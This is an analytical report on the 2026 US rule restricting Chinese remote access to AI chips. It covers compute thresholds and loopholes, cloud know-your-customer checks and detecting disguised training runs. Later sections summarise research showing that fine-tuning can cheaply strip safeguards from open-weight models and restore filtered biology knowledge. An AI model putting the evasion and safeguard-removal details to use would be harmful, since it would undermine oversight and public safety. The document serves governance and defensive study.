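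The two parts overlap. Aolani Cloud, ByteDance's Malaysian provider, would now need a licence to import the chips even if all its customers were Malaysian. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia would not need that licence, but it would need one under section 744.24 if it knew the chips would serve ByteDance above the threshold.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips of their own design made abroad. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre AI chips, and BIS now gives designers in the affected countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption. Finally, BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which it had never enforced. The new rule therefore concerns hardware, while a fixed-capability policy would also have to consider models.

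### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet-sized system with 72 Blackwell chips. Each performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000. Four cabinets have a combined TPP of 11.5 million, just under the threshold, and a fifth would exceed it.

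Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed of such a cluster in 16-bit arithmetic:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A run commonly achieves about 40 percent of peak speed, which in this case is 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so a customer right at the threshold could perform about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. Longer jobs would take as follows:

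| Training run | Time on a cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2.788 million GPU-hours) | About 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | About 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American state laws | More than 10 years |

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, then among the best open-weight models, in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same speed in the arithmetic used for training. The company reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for the final training, a figure that excludes earlier experiments. On 758 chips, that would take 3,678 hours, or about 153 days. A Chinese customer could therefore train a similar model on rented chips without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24, though it would be far behind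 the leading models of late 2026.

These times depend on the training method. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of its work, and chips like the H100 can process these twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If a developer got the full doubling in speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take six to seven months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still take more than five years, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

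The reported Chinese rentals are much larger than the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 are about 50 times, and the 36,000 planned for ByteDance are more than 100 times. The new threshold is also much smaller than the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule, whose cap for a middle-tier country would have been enough for 65 customers at the new threshold.

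The threshold measures the combined speed of the rented chips, regardless of how long the customer keeps them. A customer that rented 700 H100s for three years would stay below it, while one that rented 800 for a week would exceed it. Yet the first customer would get more than 130 times as many chip-hours. A limit on total computation would treat the two the other way round. But exporters can apply a limit on speed more easily, because they have to decide whether they need a licence before anyone has used the chips.

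### Who falls outside the control

The following invented cases show how the parts of section 744.24 work together. They do not cover the separate licence for the five added countries or any other sanctions.

| Case | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships 2,000 H100s to Japan, knowing that 1,000 are for Tencent | Yes | Chinese customer above the threshold |
| The Japanese operator leases Tencent only 500 | No, if it has no other Chinese customers | Below the threshold |
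| A French start-up rents 20,000 H100s in Japan | No | Headquarters outside the listed countries |
| ByteDance rents 20,000 H100s in Japan to recommend videos | No | Exempt use |
| ByteDance rents 20,000 H100s in Texas | Apparently not | No export, reexport or in-country transfer |

The Texas case is the hardest to settle. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule describes a control on "overseas data centers", but a later passage refers to data centres "wherever located", which seems to include the United States. However, the licence requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country, so moving chips from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas is none of the three.

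Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) support this reading in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis published two weeks after the rule took effect. They write that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If they are right, BIS has closed the foreign gap but left the domestic one open, the combination Tan warned against. Fear of American surveillance might still keep some Chinese firms from doing so. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access itself, even when nothing is exported.

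A customer could also divide its rentals among several suppliers. If three unconnected companies in different countries each leased 700 H100s to the same Chinese firm, none of the companies would exceed the threshold, but the firm would have 2,100 chips. The divided chips would be of limited use for one large training run, because chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly. Splitting matters much less for inference, since each site can run its own copies of a model. If the customer connected the sites itself, they might meet the definition of linked data centres, but the operators might not know about the other sites.

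Companies may be able to escape the headquarters test by moving. An AI start-up that left Beijing for Singapore and had no Chinese parent would seem to fall outside the control, even with the same founders and staff. BIS demands that sellers look into indirect ownership and control, which should expose a move that exists only on paper. It is less clear what a seller should do when the company has really moved.

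### The stated reasons and the threshold

BIS's reasons relate to both goals. It wants to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced AI models on American chips. It also warns that such models could support military and intelligence work, for example by making weapons of mass destruction more effective or by aiding cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to do so.

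The threshold is well suited to controlling training. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months, a developer would need about 49,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, which is about 64 times the threshold. Even a run a tenth of that size would need more than six times the threshold to finish in the same time. The control should therefore apply to any frontier-scale training run by a Chinese company in a foreign data centre, as long as the parties know who the customer is and are honest about the work. Even an operator that underestimated such a customer's chips by half would still notice that the customer was far over the threshold.

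Such a low threshold also catches companies with no prospect of competing at the frontier. A Chinese game developer or bank could easily have a use for 800 H100s. BIS can grant these customers licences, but someone has to apply and officials have to examine each case.

BIS also says it chose a level of computing power at which companies could run advanced models, and the threshold is more permissive for this use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs two servers. A customer just below the threshold could run 47 copies, each of which could answer many users at once. That is a small service for ByteDance but a large one for a research group or a government department.

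The threshold addresses the concern about weapons least well. It is the same for all of Country Group D:5, which includes North Korea and Iran as well as China. China's leading developers would gain little from renting 700 more H100s, but a weapons programme in a country with few advanced chips could gain a good deal. Section 744.24 would not require a licence for that rental, although American sanctions and the older controls on weapons-related services might well forbid it.

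The rule would usually not cover a private group that wanted help with a biological weapon, because the group would have no headquarters in a listed country and could work with a tiny fraction of 758 H100s. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction when it discusses what companies from the listed countries might do for their governments. The rule therefore treats weapons as part of a rivalry between states, and BIS did not design any part of section 744.24 to prevent everyone from gaining a particular capability.

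### Legal disputes

The main legal dispute so far is over the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS makes several claims about this in the rule, and Morrison Foerster consider them significant but contestable. If operators relied on the old advisory opinions for deals that already needed a licence, BIS could investigate those deals for violations before November 2026; otherwise, the operators need to worry only about the new requirements.

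The operators have good arguments. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, agrees that the old rules did not bar such rentals, and NVIDIA had said the same in public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also said in its May guidance that, until further notice, the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with the regulations. These arguments would not protect an operator that had lied about its customers or had known that the chips would serve a military purpose. BIS had warned about the second case in May 2025.

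A second objection is that BIS lacks the power to regulate remote access at all, and a company challenging the rule could quote Senator McCormick in support. BIS has a reasonable answer, since it has long had power over chip shipments and can refuse one because of its intended use. Its position looks weaker when an operator only changes customers, because the chips stay where they are and the new customer never possesses them. But the Export Control Reform Act defines an in-country transfer to include a change in end use. Wiley thinks the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

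BIS also took the unusual step of issuing the rule without first publishing a draft for comment. Johnson reports that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act for permission. Johnson also cites the American Action Forum, a policy organisation, which says that agencies often reserve such interim final rules for emergencies. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

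The rule's authorship is also odd. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This does not make the rule invalid, but it is consistent with earlier reports that the Commerce Department had shelved several drafts of its own. BIS officials must now interpret the threshold and decide on each licence, although their agency took pains to say that others wrote the rule.

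In the press release, BIS defends the rule's purpose of bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, but does not address the objections about earlier deals. When it responds to public comments, BIS could address those objections, change the threshold or explain how to add up customers. The deadline for existing services falls 29 days after the comment period closes, so operators may have to apply for licences before they know whether BIS will revise the rule.

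## Can cloud providers spot a frontier-scale training run?

A cloud provider will almost certainly notice a customer renting enough chips for a frontier-scale training run, one about as large as the biggest of its time. Such a run uses tens of thousands of chips for months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The provider will find it harder to determine who ultimately controls the customer and whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one. Control matters under the November 2026 rule, which applies only if the seller knows that the chips will serve companies from the listed countries.

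### The size of the run

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of that size in 100 days on rented H100s that work at 40 percent of their peak speed. Dividing the total by what one chip can do in 100 days gives the number of chips:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4) ≈ 146,000 chips

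Over 100 days, those chips would run for about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The cluster would be more than 190 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

The leading runs of late 2026 are probably larger, although developers rarely publish the figures. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of growth at that rate would give the figures in the right-hand column.

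| | Grok 4's size | One year's growth later |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| H100s needed for 100 days | 146,000 | 731,000 |
| Or Blackwell chips | 58,000 | 289,000 |
| Cost at $2 per H100-hour | $700 million | $3.5 billion |

Different assumptions change these numbers, but the customer would still be large. A developer that spread the smaller run over 200 days would need 73,000 H100s. If it also got the full doubling in speed from 8-bit arithmetic, it would need about 37,000, still almost 50 times the threshold. Large customers negotiate their own prices, but even at $1 per chip-hour the original run would cost $350 million.

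The final training run is also only part of the computation a developer uses. Egan and Heim note that developing a model could take two to four times as much computation as training it. Checking a customer's total use is safer than looking for one enormous run, because a leading model can come from a smaller run than its predecessor. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments.

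Few developers operate at this scale. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and there should be about 30 by the start of 2027. The count covers only announced models, so any secret runs would add to the total.

A training run stands out to a cloud provider only while its size is near the frontier. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4 was the leading model of 2023, but by the end of 2025 a customer could have trained its equivalent with a small share of that data centre.

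### What the provider can see

The provider learns a good deal about the example run without opening a single file:

| Information | In the example run | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 146,000 H100s | A leading AI developer or a very large AI service |
| Duration | Almost constant use for 100 days | One long job, not a series of small ones |
| Networking | Fast links between the chips, little traffic with the internet | Training, since a public service constantly exchanges data with its users |
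| Power | About 150 megawatts, with many chips peaking together | Training |
| Payment | About $700 million | A customer with very rich backers |

The power figure is one server's power draw multiplied by the number of servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, against a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The example run would need about 18,300 such servers, and cooling would add to the total power. The same paper cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 percent of the power capacity unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21 percent because its servers did not all peak at the same moment.

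The provider usually knows about the customer before a frontier-scale training run begins. Egan and Heim point out that nobody orders thousands of scarce chips through a website. The customer has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, who will want to know that it can pay.

### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim modelled their KYC scheme on the rules for American banks, which must also report suspicious activity. The scheme would work as follows:

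1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the checks loses access.
3. The provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and compares their answers with government registries. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider also asks what the computing power is for, in broad terms, and whether the customer will sublet it.
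4. The provider keeps records and reports customers that match a high-risk profile. Warning signs include money from an unclear source, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models need.
5. The government investigates and can order the provider to suspend or end the service. Companies on the Entity List would need a licence to rent above the threshold, and providers that deliberately broke the rules would face penalties.

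If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the example run would trigger the 50 percent warning on day 10 and reach the threshold on day 20, with four-fifths of the training still to do. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because most customers use far less or far more compute than the threshold.

The history of banking suggests that penalties affect compliance. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators imposed a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston. Reports then rose sharply, but so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. A cloud provider that expects $700 million from one customer has a strong reason not to ask awkward questions, so a know-your-customer scheme would need someone to check the providers too.

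Heim and colleagues propose a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records and verifying what customers tell them, providers would help protect models from theft and enforce rules on developers. For example, a provider could refuse to host a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. But providers can't block a particular model, because they would have to see the customer's code to recognise it.

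### Telling training from inference

A company with millions of users may need as many chips to run its model as another company needs to train one. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there could be other very large users. A cloud provider can therefore tell from the number of chips that a customer could train a frontier model, but not whether it is doing so.

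This uncertainty matters a great deal for a law that requires developers to report large training runs, but it hardly affects the November 2026 rule, which covers both activities and exempts only recommender systems.

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could spot a frontier-scale training run. It would list the few types of cluster that could train a frontier model, then record how known jobs behave on them. Customers with such a cluster would declare what they were doing, and the provider would compare the declaration with its own measurements and follow up any mismatch. In earlier research they review, programs distinguished between ten AI model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, since a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

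More recently, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether such methods still work when training is deliberately disguised. It used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as video rendering. Nearly half of the training runs used some form of disguise.

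The resulting program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. Energy use helps to identify training. After each forward pass through the model, training needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much computation. Training on a given text therefore uses about three times as much energy as only processing it.

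Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the program in response. In the hardest test, the evader had studied how the program worked and used a disguise that was new to the program. The program caught between 43 and 87 percent of the training. It did much better on jobs that used several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent. But no job used more than eight chips, so the results are only indirect evidence about a cluster of 146,000 chips.

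A 3 percent false-alarm rate would be a problem for a provider that tested every customer, because the test would wrongly flag 300 of every 10,000 innocent jobs. If the provider tested only the few dozen customers with enough chips for a frontier-scale run, it might get one false alarm, which its staff could resolve by talking to the customer. The test therefore works best as a second step, after the provider has used its billing records to identify the largest customers.

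Power measurements could also give an outsider evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a single H200. The method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for previously unseen AI models. But an inspector could hardly fit probes to every chip in a large data centre.

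Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect training from a single meter on a site's electricity supply. In a large run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, which produces a regular pulse in the site's power use. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a site that only ran finished models would set off about three false alarms a day if an inspector judged each five-minute period separately.

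Detection improved when Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day's readings. They caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective of eight disguises, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. If the same held at full scale, hiding a $700 million run would cost an extra $650 million to $1.9 billion. The method has not been tested on readings from a real data centre, and other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger false alarms.

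Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, even when nobody is hiding anything. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so much of the run looks like an ordinary service. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the computation used to train reasoning models this way was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

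A developer has to rent the chips whatever it calls the work, so a control on rented capacity, such as the November 2026 rule, covers reinforcement learning as easily as older methods. A law that counts only training FLOP has to specify whether to include the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and how to treat related work such as using one model to write training material for another. Epoch AI still considers training compute totals useful for deciding which developers deserve scrutiny, even though the totals predict a model's abilities less well than they used to.

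### Megaspeed and the limits of ownership checks

A customer can hide its identity more easily than its size. The best-documented test of ownership checks involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They record US$13.3 billion of contracts for hardware that US rules restricted for China.

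Some of the largest deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry records a deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to nearly $3.5 million per system, which suggests that each system is a 72-chip cabinet rather than an eight-chip server. If so, and if the two entries don't overlap, the systems contained about 76,000 Blackwells, which would be more than enough for the example run.

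Apex's connection to Alibaba was not hard to find. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, report that Apex's registered address is in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping business Lazada. Corporate records also show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. A basic ownership check on Apex should have revealed its link to China. At the time, however, a Chinese parent company did not generally make a rental illegal.

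According to Thairath Online, a Thai news outlet, Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, that company sold it to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official NVIDIA cloud partner. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) also found corporate records that connect the company to past Chinese state investment.

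A check of Megaspeed's shareholders alone would have ended with a Singaporean owner. Egan and Heim's scheme would also have required checking who controlled the company and where its money came from. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed had just $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton cites a report of near-empty offices and of a Malaysian data centre where US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. Such warning signs should lead to a closer investigation, though they don't prove that anyone broke the law.

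The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 because of concerns that advanced hardware might have gone to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing, and China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes Megaspeed's claim that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and NVIDIA found no evidence of illegal transfers.

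The records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China. They also do not show who ultimately used the computing power, or whether Chinese firms had remote access to it. A chip seller could therefore have examined Megaspeed's contracts and still not known who was using the chips. Ownership checks need to cover every reseller, and the last company in the chain has to keep records of its customers.

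### Runs spread over several providers

A developer could also divide a run so that no provider sees all of it. If five providers shared the example run equally, each would supply about 29,000 H100s and perform 10^26 FLOP. The developer would still be an extraordinarily large customer of each provider, at nearly 40 times the November 2026 threshold. To stay below that threshold at every provider, the developer would need at least 193 separate providers, and the slow connections between them would slow the run.

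Dividing a run among a few large sites is much more practical, and developers may have honest reasons to do it. Epoch AI suggests they could keep scaling up training by spreading it over more clusters, so providers can't treat every customer with several sites as suspicious. The "linked data centers" provision of the November 2026 rule helps only where operators know of a customer's other sites.

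Egan and Heim want providers to compare information about their largest customers. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what the law allows. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that providers can detect a divided run if each can reliably recognise training on its own chips. A provider that refused to take part would leave a gap, especially if it were in a country with no such rules.

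### Developers with their own data centres

When a developer owns its data centre, there is no customer to screen under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Heim and colleagues would treat the developer as its own provider and require it to keep the same records as other providers. That would close the legal gap, but the developer would be reporting on itself.

Outsiders can check some of what a company reports. A seller knows who bought 146,000 chips, and in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their users, with KYC checks on the buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use. These methods show how much a company could train, but not when it starts a particular run. Kimpson and colleagues designed their power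 meter for cases where the inspector does not trust the operator, so it could provide evidence of when a run starts if a government had the right to install it.

This gap matters much more for early warning of every frontier-scale run, including those of American developers, than for controls on Chinese companies abroad, because those companies already need a licence to own restricted chips.

### Customer confidentiality

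Cloud customers pay for privacy as well as chips, and an AI developer's code and data may be its most valuable property. Providers can check size and ownership without access to that code or data. Chip-hours, payments and company records are enough to identify a customer that could carry out a frontier-scale run, and confidential computing doesn't hide any of these.

Measurements from individual servers raise greater privacy concerns. Rahman and Tajdari's readings show how heavily a chip is being used but not what it is computing. However, Heim and colleagues caution that some technical records could still expose details of a customer's data. They would limit close monitoring to customers who use very large amounts of computing power, which would exempt nearly all others.

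Egan and Heim also worry that customers who value privacy would leave American providers for ones in countries with looser rules. They want other governments to adopt the same standards and see the threat of withholding American chips as a way to enforce them.

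## How small are the runs that matter for misuse?

Because developers have published the parameters of very capable AI models, an attacker can misuse one without training it from scratch. The attacker only needs enough chips to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, runs on 32 H100s, and the fine-tuning in several misuse studies took fewer than 30 chip-hours. Cloud providers routinely handle jobs of this size.

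### Running an open-weight model

To run a model quickly, the chips have to hold all of its parameters in memory. Developers often store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which loses a little accuracy but cuts the memory to a quarter. For a model with a trillion parameters:

1 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 GB

An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of memory, so the model fits, with some room left for the text it processes. The server's combined TPP is about 127,000, or 1 percent of the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

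Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, comes close to this example. According to the documentation for *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a compressed version, the full model takes up about 555 GB, and anyone with eight H100s should use the full model instead. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, also lists eight H100s as the requirement. The weights exceed 500 GB because developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

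Kimi K3 is much bigger. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Spheron, another cloud company, reports that the files take up 1,561 GB, about 160 GB more than the 4-bit calculation predicts. It also reports that the smallest documented H100 set-up for the model has 32 chips.

| Model | Weights | H100s | Share of the threshold | Cost per hour at $2 to $5 per chip |
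|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 8 | 1% | $16 to $40 |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 555 GB | 8 | 1% | $16 to $40 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 32 | 4% | $64 to $160 |

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer can do the same job. AMD got Kimi K3 running on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. Northflank, which helps companies host models, notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use. That advice is for businesses with many users, and a small group can manage with the minimum.

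The computation is tiny beside a frontier-scale training run. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a group asks Kimi K3 a thousand hard questions and the model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each:

2 × 104 billion × 10 million tokens ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about one fifty-millionth of 10^26 FLOP. Renting the 32 chips for a full day to do it would cost the group between $1,500 and $3,800.

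Some misuse would not involve a cloud provider. GMI Cloud also lists a coding model that fits on one chip with 32 GB of memory, and a person can buy such a chip and put it in a desktop computer. Models this small are weaker than Kimi K3, but they are improving too.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 10 million tokens would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. One H100 at peak speed could do that in about half an hour. In practice the job would take longer and need more chips, since training requires extra memory for every parameter it adjusts, but the total would still be small.

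*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts one adversarial fine-tuning run from recent research at about 10 hours on a single H200, or $50. Removing the safeguards in open-weight models is relatively easy and usually cheap, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A $50 training job can make a model more compliant or teach it a narrow skill, but making a model much more capable in general costs far more. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning and letting it think for longer. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the extra training probably used less than a tenth of the original computation. But a tenth of a 10^25 FLOP run is still 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy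 a cluster at the November 2026 threshold for more than five weeks and cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### Evidence from biology

OpenAI ran the best-funded public test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on chips. They fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could, using OpenAI's own training methods, biology data and a web browser.

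The resulting model scored much higher on several biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused to answer and could browse. It still did worse than expert humans at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on only one of OpenAI's four internal tests, by one point. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help that other open-weight models already offered. OpenAI had an interest in this result, which contributed to its decision to release the model. But the team didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerated the risk gpt-oss added.

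Even this $1 million budget fits under the November 2026 threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 758 H100s would take about four weeks to spend it.

Some specialised biology models need far less. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied Evo 2, which predicts genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers had left out the viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, as a precaution. Wei, Che and colleagues tested how quickly fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge:

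| Ability | Chip time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling a virus closely related to those in the new data | 0.72 H100-hours | As good as on harmless sequences from the original training |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 28.9 H100-hours | Correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |
| Modelling more distantly related viruses | Up to 2,000 training steps, the same number as for mutations | Modest gain in one family of viruses, no significant gain in another |

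At $5 per chip-hour, the first two jobs would cost less than $4 and less than $150, respectively. But a correlation of 0.164 is weak, and modelling a sequence well is far short of designing a working virus. The study shows that leaving out data gave this model little protection against fine-tuning on related data, though not that anyone could use the result to make a weapon.

Filtering training data may work better for language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data seemed to withstand more fine-tuning on dangerous biology than any earlier study had tried. The Singapore Consensus also describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Partial filtering seems to achieve less. OpenAI left out about half of several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. Filtering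 protects the public only if every developer of a strong open-weight model does it, since an attacker can otherwise download an unfiltered one.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with twelve others. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, compared with a reference score of 31 percent for human experts. Ten of the models refused at most 36 percent of the high-risk biology requests in a set that a model should refuse.

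Good test scores don't necessarily mean that a novice can do anything with a model's answers. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans and gave zero to nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial didn't include a comparison group working without AI or any fine-tuned models, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

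One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of the combined total for all Kimi K3 users. With so few people, this could reflect the person more than the model. But a fixed-capability goal fails if even one group gets effective help, so the highest score matters more for that goal than the median, which was zero. A much larger trial could show whether such results recur.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that before releasing a model, developers test what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, because ordinary tests set only a lower limit on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues ran such tests in 2025. Their result was reassuring, but it applies to the models of that time, and open-weight models have become much stronger since then.

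### Evidence from hacking tests

Researchers usually measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person or an AI agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an open-weight coding model with eight H100-hours, which cost less than $36. Their 36 test challenges came from a competition for high-school students, and before any improvement, the agent solved 58 percent of them on a single attempt.

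The budget raised performance by more than 40 percent over this baseline. Most of the gain came from inference, where the model tried repeatedly and revised its approach after each failure. Fine-tuning on just 33 of the model's own successful attempts also helped. However, an attacker can retry freely only on a copy of the target, such as a downloaded program, because a live system may lock the account or raise an alarm after a few failures.

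Wallace and colleagues found much less. They trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, but its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. In five more realistic simulated networks, the model never succeeded without hints. It failed mainly because it was bad at general skills, such as managing its time and using its tools, and more training on hacking didn't fix that.

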